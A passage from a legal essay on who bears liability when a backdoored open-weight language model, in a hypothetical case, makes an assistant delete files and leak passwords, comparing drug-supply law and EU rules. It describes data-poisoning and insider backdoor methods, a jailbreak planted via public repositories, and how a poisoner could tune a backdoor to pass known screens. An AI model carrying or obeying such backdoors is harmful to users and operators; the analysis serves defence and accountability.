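This wording follows a 1997 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95). The British version of the defence depended on what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence. The Court dismissed the complaint because nothing showed that British judges would apply the statute that way, but it read the defence narrowly. A producer cannot rely on the usual practice in its industry, and the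 law presumes that it knows the most advanced science, provided that knowledge was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, thought it unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal.

Under this standard, it makes no difference whether Birch had heard of Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft published it on the open web in February 2026, months before Birch's launch. If an expert witness ran the same scanner on the same file years later and found the backdoor, the defence would fail.

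A detection method published in 2028 could also end Birch's defence. The article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control, and Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. For software, control includes the ability to supply updates. A court might therefore require Birch to prove that the backdoor stayed undiscoverable for as long as Birch could update the assistant.

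### The infected-blood judgment

Responsibility is harder to assign when every available test would have missed the backdoor. The best-known judgment on this problem is *A v National Blood Authority*, a 2001 decision of the English High Court. The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis they could not identify. No screening test for the virus existed when the earliest claimants received their transfusions, so the Authority knew that some of its bags were infected but could not tell which ones.

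The judge, Michael Burton, first held that the infected blood was defective because people were entitled to expect clean blood. Doctors knew about the risk, but the public did not. He then rejected the development-risk defence, which in his view protects a producer only while the existence of the danger is unknown. Once the danger is known, or accessible research would have revealed it, a producer that continues to supply the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are defective.

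Other courts have disagreed about this. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose reusable mineral-water bottle had exploded and injured a child. Hairline cracks were a well-known risk in such bottles, so it did not matter whether any inspection could have found this one. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court allowed the defence for blood infected with HIV, because the donor had given it too soon after infection for the test to detect the virus, even though that risk was also well known. Burton considered the Dutch decision and did not follow it.

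### Whether the same argument defeats the defence for a backdoor

Birch's customers could use the blood judgment to make the following argument:

1. Backdoors in downloaded models are a known risk.
2. A known risk defeats the defence, even if nobody could have found the defect in the particular product.
3. The defence therefore fails for the backdoor in Birch's assistant.

#### Is the risk known?

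There is strong evidence that the risk is known. Before Birch's launch, researchers had published working backdoors in language models, shown that these can survive fine-tuning, and released tools to look for them. Tesauro's opinion would help the victims further, because he thought even one isolated scientific warning could make a risk foreseeable.

Birch could object that this describes the risk too generally, because if knowing that software has bugs were enough to defeat the defence, no software company could ever use it. That objection is fair against a vague warning that AI may behave unexpectedly, but it is much weaker here because the published research describes the same mechanism, a planted response to a secret trigger, and the same kind of harm. Only the trigger and the identity of the poisoned model were unknown. The defence could still protect a company if the hidden behaviour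 were of a kind nobody had yet described.

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable might not help the seller. It would show that testing could not have found the defect, but publishing it would make the risk better known. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

#### Does a known risk defeat the defence?

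It is less certain whether a known risk is enough, because the Court of Justice has not settled the question and an English judgment does not bind courts in the EU. Later English judges have also criticised other parts of Burton's reasoning, particularly on what makes a product defective. The Directive's wording gives Birch some support, since the test in Article 11 is whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", which most naturally means the defectiveness of the product that caused the damage.

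Burton's reading fits the Directive's purpose better. On the opposite reading, a company could knowingly sell a product with a dangerous flaw in one item in every hundred and pay no damages, as long as the flaw was impossible to find.

Arden could argue that its model is more like a drug with an unsuspected side effect in every pill than like an infected bag of blood. The defence most clearly covers cases like the drug. Every copy of Arden's model has the backdoor, whereas most of the bags were clean. A victim would answer that a bag corresponds to a base model, not to a copy of one, because some base models are poisoned and a buyer cannot tell which.

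The victim's comparison seems better, because scientists already understand how a backdoor causes harm and the only open question is whether this model has one. It is imperfect, though, because the Blood Authority had some idea of how many donors were infected, while nobody has a reliable figure for how many base models contain backdoors. A court that thought the risk was still mostly theoretical might let Arden and Birch use the defence.

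#### Does the poisoner's knowledge count?

A poisoner's knowledge of a backdoor should not make the defect discoverable if the poisoner was an outsider, though a victim might argue that it does. The Court of Justice requires the knowledge to be accessible, and an outsider's secret is even less accessible than an article in a Manchurian journal. Burton suggested that unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory would also fall outside the standard.

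If Arden planted the backdoor, it could claim the defence only on a very literal reading of Recital 52, which makes a company's actual knowledge irrelevant. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, because the rule exists to stop companies from benefiting from their ignorance, not to protect one that hid a defect on purpose. Birch could still argue that it had no access to Arden's secret, and would then face only the argument about known risks.

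#### Does this turn the seller into an insurer?

The main objection in principle is that Birch would have to pay for harm that no test could have prevented, and so would become its customers' insurer. Burton largely accepted this consequence. He thought a producer who keeps supplying a product with a known risk should take responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or in some other way. He applied this even to the Blood Authority, which had to keep supplying hospitals. Birch has more freedom, since it can choose another base model, restrict what the assistant may delete, or decide not to sell the assistant.

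The objection is stronger when it concerns whether insurance would be available. Infected bags of blood harm a few patients at a time, so an insurer can estimate the cost from past cases. A backdoor in a popular base model could harm the customers of many companies in the same week, and insurers have almost no history of such claims. Small firms might be unable to buy cover at a reasonable price.

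European lawmakers chose to include the defence, so they must have meant to excuse sellers for some undiscoverable defects, though they can hardly have meant to excuse them for every well-hidden one. If the defence succeeds, the 400 households bear the loss unless they can prove that somebody was careless. A court should probably reject the defence for an ordinary backdoor, though Birch would have a reasonable case on appeal.

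### Countries that have removed the defence

Not all member states allow the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products. Spain removed it for food and medicines, France for products derived from the human body, and Hungary for medicines. Germany makes drug companies liable for unknown risks under a separate law. Most other member states allow the defence in full.

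Under Article 18 of the new Directive, states can keep such exceptions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also create new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the measure is proportionate and serves a public interest such as public security or public health. The state must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could plausibly argue that public security justifies removing the defence for AI products that can delete files or make payments.

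Birch's customers may therefore get different results in different countries. If Finland keeps its rule, a family in Helsinki could recover its €1,500 even if no test could have found the backdoor. A family in Amsterdam with the same loss might get nothing if the court followed the Dutch decision of 1999.

### The American counterpart

American lawyers call this the "state of the art" problem, and the answer usually depends on the type of defect. A manufacturer generally cannot escape liability for a manufacturing defect by showing that inspection could not have found it, and the Illinois heparin ruling fits this pattern. For a dangerous design or a missing warning, most states hold the manufacturer liable only if the risk was foreseeable. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), for example, the Supreme Court of California allowed an asbestos company to argue that the danger could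 not have been known when it sold its products.

If a court treated Arden's backdoor as a manufacturing defect, it would probably not help Arden or Birch that every scanner had missed it. If the customers instead claimed that Birch should have warned them, Birch could argue that nobody could have known of the danger. The customers' obvious reply would be to cite the published research on backdoors.

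In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a hospital could be strictly liable for hepatitis in a transfusion, even if nobody could have detected the virus. The Illinois legislature soon overrode the decision with a law like those that protect blood suppliers in other states, because legislators thought patients needed blood more than they needed the right to sue. A company that sells home-computer assistants would find it much harder to win that kind of protection.

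## The duty to check what one builds on

Strict liability can make Birch pay for a backdoor that nobody could have found, but it does not set how thoroughly Birch should look for one before selling the assistant. Drug regulators have detailed rules for checking ingredients, most of them written after poisonings that a known test would have prevented. The European Union now imposes a vaguer duty on software makers. The drug rules are a useful guide, but several of the closest equivalent checks for a language model prove only where the model came from.

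### What a drug maker does with each delivery

American drug makers follow section 211.84 of the federal drug regulations, which appears in eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*. It covers every component of a medicine, including inactive ones such as the liquid base of a syrup. When a delivery arrives, the manufacturer must:

1. Keep each lot out of production until its quality control unit has released it.
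2. Take representative samples from each shipment, deciding how many containers to open on statistical grounds and in light of the supplier's record.
3. Run at least one identity test, which shows whether the substance is what the label states. If a test specific to that substance exists, the manufacturer must use it.
4. Test the component against written specifications for purity, strength and quality.
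5. Reject any lot that fails.

The manufacturer may accept the supplier's certificate of analysis in place of the fourth step if it still runs a specific identity test itself and validates the supplier's results "at appropriate intervals". It could validate them by sending occasional samples for full testing and comparing the results with the certificate.

The manufacturer must run the identity test even if the supplier has a perfect record. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* explains that a supplier may mislabel a container, or somebody may swap its contents during shipping or storage. A supplier's good record reveals little about what happens after it ships the goods, so the manufacturer must take its samples after delivery and generally cannot use a sample that the supplier sent ahead.

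The ingredient's maker also has duties, because American law treats the ingredient itself as a drug. The maker tests each batch before release and issues the certificate, and the buyer then does its own checks. Since 2012 the legal definition of good manufacturing practice has also included "managing the risk of and establishing the safety of raw materials". This matters in cases like heparin, where someone added the contaminant several steps before the ingredient reached a drug factory.

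FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023) applies these rules to diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, the solvents behind the syrup deaths. The official limit for either in glycerine is 0.10%. The official identity test includes an infrared measurement, which confirms that the liquid is glycerine but is not suitable for detecting the two poisons. The test also includes gas chromatography, which can measure each poison down to the limit. A manufacturer that ran only the infrared measurement might correctly identify a drum as glycerine but miss enough poison to harm its customers.

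The guidance also recommends testing every container, because the FDA has seen contamination vary widely between containers. It recommends that manufacturers know who originally made the ingredient and who has repacked or distributed it since. These recommendations are not binding, but the 0.10% limit is binding wherever the official standard includes it in a component's identity test.

The European Union puts more emphasis on the factory. Under its medicines law, as amended in 2011, a drug maker must audit the firms that make and distribute its active ingredients, or hire someone to do so. Since July 2013, most imported active ingredients have also needed a written confirmation from the exporting country's regulator, although the EU exempts countries whose controls it considers equivalent. The regulator confirms that it inspects the factory regularly and will tell the EU promptly about failures,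 and that the factory meets standards at least equal to the EU's.

Under a rule like this, a Chinese regulator would have had to vouch for Changzhou SPL, a plant it had probably never inspected. But a written confirmation covers a factory, not a particular batch. It also does not apply to inactive ingredients such as glycerine, for which the drug maker assesses the risk and then decides what standards are appropriate.

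### The same checks for a model

| Drug rule | Counterpart for a model | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity test | File hash and signature | Birch has the file that Arden released |
| Record of the original maker and later handlers | Statement of origin | What Arden claims about the model's history |
| Certificate of analysis | Independent test report | Certain tests found nothing in that version |
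| Validation at intervals | Repeat checks | The report's results hold for Birch's copy, or newer tests also find nothing |

A hash is a checksum that is practically impossible to forge. Arden can sign it with a secret key, and anyone can then verify the signature with Arden's public key. Birch should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who can replace the weights there may be able to replace the key too. Birch should also avoid compressed copies made by strangers, because compression changes the weights and the hash no longer matches Arden's. Birch would do better to download the original and compress it itself.

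A hash, like any checksum, proves only origin, and so does a signature. Both are weaker than a drug maker's identity test, which is done on the substance itself and would at least rule out a drum of pure solvent. Checking a hash is more like checking that the drum's seal is unbroken.

A statement of origin would name the datasets, earlier models and training methods used to make a model. Software makers already list a program's components in a similar document, called a bill of materials. In seminar slides, Garberding (2026) identifies CycloneDX ML-BOM and SPDX 3.0 as formats that extend bills of materials to AI. CycloneDX ML-BOM has fields for a model's architecture, training settings, datasets and performance.

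This statement also doesn't prove that the model is harmless, and it proves origin only if Arden is honest and well informed. Arden could accurately name a dataset without knowing that somebody had poisoned it. But if researchers later find poisoned examples in a public dataset, Birch can use the statement to check whether Arden trained on it. In Panama, by contrast, the copied certificates hid where the syrup base had come from. Buyers can also use the statement to ask about raw materials, which for a model are mainly the training data.

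Only the test report bears on whether the model is safe. A useful report states the hash of the version tested, the methods used and the kinds of bad behaviour the tester looked for. The tester could also plant known backdoors in spare copies of the model and report how many its methods found. Without that figure, a buyer cannot tell whether a test that finds nothing means the model is clean or the test is weak. Scores for coding or general knowledge do not count as safety tests because they miss what somebody has added, as the infrared test for glycerine does.

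No model report could include an equivalent of the 0.10% limit on glycol, because a tester who does not know the trigger cannot measure how often a backdoor works. Also, even a weak backdoor is harmful, unlike a trace of glycol.

Arden's weights do not vary as batches of a drug do, so repeat checks serve a different purpose for models. Birch should repeat its checks when Arden releases a new version or researchers publish a better test. It should also test the finished assistant, because Birch's fine-tuning may have changed how a backdoor behaves.

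The European audit requirement is the hardest rule to copy. A drug maker can insist on an audit as a condition of buying, but Birch pays Arden nothing and has no contract that would let it inspect Arden's computers. Government confirmation would suit open weights better, because one inspection could serve every firm that downloaded them. But governments would have to trust each other's inspectors, which is harder for AI than for medicines because many governments see foreign models as a security threat.

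### What EU law asks of software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Article 13(5), in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate other firms' components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. The duty also covers free and open-source components that were not supplied commercially, so the fact that Arden's model was free does not excuse Birch.

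The Act's recitals, on the EU's official legal site EUR-Lex, list four things a manufacturer might do:

- Check whether the component has a CE mark, by which its maker declares that it complies with EU rules.
- Check whether it receives regular security updates.
- Look it up in public databases of known vulnerabilities.
- Carry out additional security tests.

Only the last of these actions could reveal an unknown backdoor. The recital calls for "one or more" of them, so Birch might argue that checking Arden's update history is enough. That argument is weak when the product is an assistant that can delete files, because the level of diligence has to match the risk.

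A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes the duty more precisely. A manufacturer should work out what its product needs from a component, then use the supplier's documents or its own tests to verify that the component provides it. Birch needs a model that does not issue destructive commands nobody asked for. Arden's documents may not address this, and Birch can test for it only on inputs it thinks to try. The draft assumes that a manufacturer cannot redesign a component it buys, but Birch retrains Arden's model, so it would be wise to treat the fine-tuned model as partly its own work and test it accordingly.

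#### Whether the duty covers weights

The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". In the draft guidance, computer code generally means the instructions a processor runs or the text that programmers write. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they are neither. Since a component must be software or hardware, a literal reading gives Birch no duty of diligence towards a bare file of weights.

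A regulator should reject this reading. The assistant as a whole has to meet the Act's security requirements, and it cannot do so if a stranger can control its model with a secret string. The Act also has a special rule for high-risk AI systems, and that rule would make little sense if lawmakers had meant to leave models out. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance.

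Arden's position is less clear. According to Orrick, the final guidance from July 2026 treats free open-source software as placed on the market if the supplier uses it to make money from other products or services, but not if it is only the free version of a paid product. Arden's free weights and paid hosting could fit either description. If the weights are not open-source software because Arden keeps its training data private, the exception for free versions does not apply, and Arden is more likely to have a manufacturer's full duties.

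#### The dates

Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, including due diligence, apply from 11 December 2027. The new product liability rules apply a year earlier. If Birch launches in January 2027, it can be strictly liable for a defective component that the Act does not yet require it to check.

This gap could last well beyond 2027. Under the final guidance, a manufacturer places a version of a program on the market only once, when it first supplies it, so later downloads of that version do not count as new placements. Birch could keep selling its January version without falling under the diligence duty, as long as it did not substantially modify the product. Replacing the product's model could be such a modification if it significantly changed the security risks, but even then Birch would not have to bring the entire older product into line with the Act.

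For products the Act fully covers, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. According to Orrick, the manufacturer must keep testing during this period and review whether new threats require new tests, because mechanically repeating an old test is not enough. This closely resembles the drug maker's duty to validate its supplier's results periodically. If a better backdoor scanner appears in 2029, a firm still supporting an assistant would have to consider using it.

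BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) gives the maximum fine for manufacturers that breach the Act as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But Birch has no official list of tests that would protect it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard for AI security. However, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the EU had not by then formally recognised any standard that would let a manufacturer presume it complied with the Act.

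### Warnings up and down the chain

A company that learns of a danger usually has to warn the people at risk. A supplier like Arden may never meet the people who use the finished product, so American courts sometimes let a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass the warning on.

The leading Californian case is *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the raw asbestos case that the court later discussed in *Ramos*. William Webb developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after handling pipes made by Special Electric's customer Johns-Manville, a very large asbestos company. The Supreme Court of California held that a supplier in this position can satisfy its duty to warn users by actually and reasonably relying on the buyer to warn them, provided that the supplier adequately warned the buyer or the buyer already knew, or should have known, about the particular danger.

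Special Electric could not use this defence. It had not shown that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Johns-Manville's general expertise about asbestos was not enough either, because the evidence did not establish that it knew how dangerous this variety was compared with others.

Arden would face the same difficulty. Birch knows, or should know, that any downloaded model may contain a backdoor, so Arden can reasonably omit a general warning. But if Arden learns that a particular version has a backdoor, it cannot rely on Birch's expertise instead of telling Birch. Arden also does not know who has downloaded its weights. Some users are professionals and others are hobbyists, which makes it harder for Arden to argue that it relied on their knowledge.

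A warning about a backdoor can also do harm, unlike the FDA's published test for contaminated heparin, which helped manufacturers without helping the poisoner. If Arden publishes the trigger, Birch can block it that afternoon, but any criminal who reads the notice can put the string on a web page. But fine-tuners need the trigger to check whether their own products still respond to it. The best compromise is probably to give the trigger privately to known product builders and hosting firms, allow them a short time to block it, and then publish it. Arden could do this more easily if it asked commercial users of its free weights for a contact address.

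Article 13(6) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to the component's maker and share any fix it has developed. This is normally sensible, because the maker can then help the component's other users. But if Arden planted the backdoor, Birch's report would warn the culprit, and the article makes no exception for this.

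Birch must also inform the authorities. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Once Birch becomes aware that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in its assistant, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. If the backdoor works only one time in five, Birch might need several complaints to reach that point.

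### Who should run the expensive test

Arden and Birch could both screen the base model for backdoors, but having every firm in the chain repeat the same costly screen would be wasteful. The following figures are invented. A thorough screen costs €40,000 and finds 60% of backdoors. One base model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and each product built on such a model causes a loss of €1.6 million, as Birch's assistant did. If a screen finds a backdoor, the firm avoids the whole loss by using another model.

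For one product, the expected saving is the chance of a backdoor, times the chance of finding it, times the loss:

0.001 × 0.6 × €1,600,000 = €960

If 500 products use the same base model, one screen before release protects all of them and saves 500 times as much.

| Who screens the model | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Birch alone | €960 | €40,000 |
| All 500 fine-tuners separately | €480,000 | €20,000,000 |
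| Arden, once | €480,000 | €40,000 |

The second row assumes that the same screen gives the same result every time, so repeating it 500 times would reveal nothing extra. On these figures, Birch would spend about €42 for every euro it saved, and Arden would save €12 for every euro it spent. An upstream screen saves as much as it costs once 42 products depend on the model.

American judges sometimes use this kind of reasoning to decide whether a company was careless. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By that standard, Birch was not careless in declining to buy a €40,000 screen, but Arden may have been.

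These conclusions depend heavily on the inputs, especially the unknown share of models with a backdoor. The screen would be worthwhile for Birch alone if more than about one model in 24 had a backdoor. A much cheaper screen would also be worthwhile. For example, a quick automated scan that found only a quarter of backdoors would save Birch €400 on average, more than its €300 cost. False alarms make screening less worthwhile. If a screen wrongly flagged 5% of clean models and each false alarm cost €20,000 to investigate, the average cost of about €1,000 would exceed Birch's €960 saving.

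The test's overall benefit is not enough to make Arden run it, because nearly all of that benefit goes to other companies and their customers. Liability can change this. Only the households' €600,000 is recoverable under the Product Liability Directive, so testing would save an expected €360 in such claims per product, or €180,000 across 500 similar products. Arden would have a good financial reason to spend €40,000 on a screen if it ultimately had to bear those claims, but almost none if the exclusion for free software protected it. Birch would then have the incentive to test but would find the test too expensive.

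#### When the tester is the poisoner

A serious flaw in the case for testing upstream is that the test is worthless if Arden planted the backdoor. Arden could skip the test and invent a clean result, or design the backdoor to pass and then run the test honestly. It could also put a valid signature on the report and the weights. A single employee at an otherwise honest company could do much the same if they both planted the backdoor and controlled the testing.

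Suppose that ten of 10,000 base models have a backdoor, five planted by the models' own developers and five by outsiders. If every developer screens its own model, the screening finds three of the outsiders' backdoors and none of the developers', so seven backdoored models reach buyers with a clean report. If an independent party screens the models instead, it finds six of the ten, and only four backdoored models reach buyers with a clean report.

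On these figures, requiring developers to test would still be worthwhile, because testing would save an average of €240,000 per model and cost €40,000. But that average doesn't help much if a buyer is worried about one particular developer. A syrup maker who relies on a chemical trader's certificate has the same problem, because the certificate is least reliable when the trader is dishonest, which is when the syrup maker most needs it. Drug law deals with this by requiring the buyer to test its own sample, which is practical because a glycol test is cheap.

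### Independent testing

An independent tester could test the model once for many fine-tuners, which would keep the cost low and give some protection against a dishonest developer. If 500 fine-tuners shared the €40,000, each would pay €80 for an expected saving of €960. The tester would publish the model's hash with its report, so Birch could confirm in a few minutes that it had the same file.

Open weights make independent testing easier. A tester can download the model without asking Arden, whereas heparin investigators depended on suppliers who could turn them away. If customers could reach the model only through Arden's servers, Arden could give the tester a clean version and everyone else a backdoored one. With downloaded weights, anyone could detect the substitution by comparing the hash of their copy with the hash of the tester's.

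Somebody still has to pay for the testing. Each fine-tuner would prefer to wait for another to commission a report and then read it for free, and a tester that Arden chooses and pays has a reason to keep Arden happy. The Cyber Resilience Act partly solves this by letting the European Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for free and open-source components. Under Recital 21 of the EUR-Lex text, firms that build on a component, its users or public authorities can pay for an attestation. Public money would be easy to justify for the most popular base models, because thousands of people would benefit without knowing that they needed the attestation.

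These programmes would need some changes to help Birch. They are for open-source components, so they may not apply to weights whose training data is secret. An attestation would also cover the Act's security requirements in general, so unless the programme specified a search for planted behaviour, a model could pass because its developer published updates and answered security reports promptly.

More fundamentally, a poisoner can prepare for a known test. The calculation used a 60% detection rate, as if backdoors were accidental flaws. But a poisoner who can run the official screen in private can keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes. The poisoner also gains more from doing this when more firms rely on a single report.

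Testers could respond by using several different methods and keeping some secret. In the invented example, a second screen that found 60% of the backdoors the first had missed would save another €192,000 across 500 products, and a third would save €76,800. A fourth would save about €31,000, less than it would cost. These figures assume that each method fails for different reasons, which may not be true. Secret methods also make a report harder to verify, so testers should reveal them after the test and replace them for the next model.

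Even a good independent report would leave some work for Birch. It would not cover the effects of Birch's own training, and it would be out of date as soon as someone published a better test. Birch should check the hash, record the version it used, watch for warnings and run any cheap scan on the finished assistant. It could also try the removal procedure that Huang and colleagues tested, if the cost were low enough.

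Birch's most valuable precaution may be to limit what the assistant can do, which doesn't require finding the backdoor. Birch could require the customer's approval before the assistant deletes more than a few files, and keep saved passwords out of the model's reach. Ordinary program code would have to enforce both limits, since a backdoored model could ignore an instruction to ask first. These limits would prevent much of the damage whatever the trigger was, and would also protect customers from the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

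## Who planted the backdoor, and whose fault it is

How much blame Arden and Birch deserve depends partly on who planted the backdoor, which the invented case has so far left open. It could have been Arden itself, an Arden employee acting in secret, an outsider who poisoned text that Arden collected for training, or someone who altered a copy of the model on a hosting site. Fault matters most to Birch's 20 business customers. The EU's strict liability law does not cover their €1,000,000 loss, so unless they can recover it under their contracts, they must prove that somebody was careless or dishonest.

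### Arden planted it

A company that trains its own model to steal passwords commits a deliberate wrong, and careful testing elsewhere in the business does not excuse it. An American court could add punitive damages, which the Arizona court ruled out in the heparin case because the companies had not known about the contaminant. Birch could not have learned about the backdoor from Arden's documents, and the signature on the file would be genuine. Birch would be at fault only for its own omissions, such as failing to limit the assistant's power over files to what it needed.

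It is not always clear whether a company has acted or only someone who works there. If Arden's chief executive ordered the backdoor, a court would treat it as Arden's own act. The case is harder if a technical director planted it without telling the board. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, that senior leaders can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

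### An employee planted it secretly

An employee has several advantages over an outsider in planting a backdoor. The examples used in a model's later training mostly come from private sources, so poisoning them usually takes inside access. Banerjee and Aarne add that an insider can study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. They also think companies probably vet later training data less strictly than text from the web. They describe one attack in which a model checking the data missed the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

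Arden could still have made the backdoor harder for the employee to plant by limiting who could change the training data, requiring a colleague to approve each change, and keeping logs that staff could not alter. If Arden did none of this, it was careless, even though the employee deceived it, but if it did all of it, the employee may be the only person at fault. Birch had no way of knowing about the backdoor in either case.

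Prosecuting the employee could also be difficult. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if the employee was working for a foreign government. Otherwise prosecutors would probably rely on the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers employees who sabotage a model using access their employer gave them.

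### An outsider poisoned the training text

Developers train models on web pages that almost anyone can write. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 learned from it. Users could then get past the model's safety training.

A poisoner may not need much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough.

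Arden's 8-billion-parameter model is within that range of sizes, but Arden trained it on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest training set in the study. Deleting files is also more complicated than producing gibberish, so the figure of 250 may not apply exactly. If it did, Arden would be unlikely to find the poison by reading its training data. At 1,000 tokens per document, Arden would have 15 billion documents, and a reviewer who read a million of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250.

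A court could reasonably expect Arden to filter its training text automatically, record where it came from and avoid sources that researchers had already identified as poisoned. Filtering helps somewhat, because the outsider cannot be sure that the poisoned text will survive it. If Arden took these precautions and the poison still got through, only the outsider is at fault. Birch had even less chance of noticing, since it never saw the text.

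### Someone altered a copy

Suppose Arden's own file was clean, but Birch downloaded a copy that a stranger had altered and uploaded again. A hash check would have revealed this in a few minutes. Birch is most clearly at fault here, because no check this quick and reliable would have prevented the harm in the other versions of the case.

Arden did little wrong if it published a signed hash and acted on reports of fake copies. If it published no hash, it deserves some of the blame, although Birch could still have downloaded the model from Arden's official page. If an intruder replaced the file on that page, the main issue is how well Arden protected its account. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signing the saved versions of a model during training, which would help Arden notice if somebody swapped the weights before release.

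American courts have considered similar tampering with medicines. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a Tylenol capsule that somebody had laced with cyanide, apparently after it left the factory. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court ruled for both the manufacturer and the shop. The packaging made tampering difficult, and the court did not require it to be tamper-proof. The ruling helps Arden more than Birch, because the shop had no quick way to check what was inside a sealed bottle.

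### When a stranger's crime excuses a careless company

A company accused of negligence may argue that somebody else's deliberate wrong broke the chain of causation, meaning that this wrong was the real cause of the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car and exploded when a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway would not be liable if he had lit the petrol on purpose, but could be if he had only been careless.

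An English court reached a different result in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out.

Under a similar rule in the American Restatement, a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Limits on who can change training data exist partly to stop disloyal employees, and filters exist partly to stop outsiders from poisoning the text. If Arden carelessly left out either precaution and this let the poisoner in, it could not escape liability by blaming the poisoner. The same applies to Birch if it skipped the hash check or gave the assistant unlimited power to delete files, because a limit on deletion would guard against dangers such as a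 stranger's web page taking control of the assistant.

However, carelessness makes a developer liable only for harm from the danger it was careless about. If Arden had negligently exaggerated how well its model filled in forms, that would not make it liable for files that a poisoner's backdoor deleted.

### The different answer under the Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive mostly avoids these arguments, since neither company can reduce what it owes a household by blaming a third party. If Arden's free release counts as commercial and no other defence succeeds, the results are:

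| Who planted the backdoor | Who may be at fault | Who owes the households €600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | Arden | Arden and Birch |
| An Arden employee | The employee, and Arden if its controls were poor | Arden and Birch |
| An outsider, in the training text | The outsider, and Arden if its filtering was poor | Arden and Birch |
| A stranger, in a copy | The stranger, and Birch if it skipped the hash check | Birch |

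Arden is not liable for the altered copy because the defect did not exist when it released the model. The stranger would count as a manufacturer under the Directive only if they supplied the copy commercially, but victims who identified the stranger could sue under ordinary tort law.

Arden has a weaker argument if an employee planted the backdoor. Recital 49 protects a company if somebody else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the company's will. That would help Arden if a thief had leaked an unfinished model, but Arden chose to release this one, even though it did not know about the backdoor.

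The law treats a customer's own fault differently from a stranger's. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the customer carelessly contributed to the damage, for example by ignoring an update in which Birch had blocked the trigger.

### Convicting managers who did not know

American drug law can punish people who did not know their product was adulterated. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran a wholesaler that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. A jury convicted him of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs but could not agree on whether his company was guilty.

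The Court upheld the manager's conviction without requiring proof that he knew of the violation. It reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that courts should not convict an innocent manager unless Congress has clearly authorized it.

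In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. The FDA had written to him in 1970 about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and in 1971 it found rodents in one in Baltimore. He had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", who were largely the same people in both cities. The Court held that managers in his position must prevent violations, not just correct them, unless doing so is "objectively impossible". He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

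These laws do not cover a home-computer assistant. If a similar law did, Birch's chief executive could plausibly argue that nobody could have found a well-hidden backdoor. That argument would fail for the altered copy, because comparing two hashes is easy.

### The supplier's guaranty

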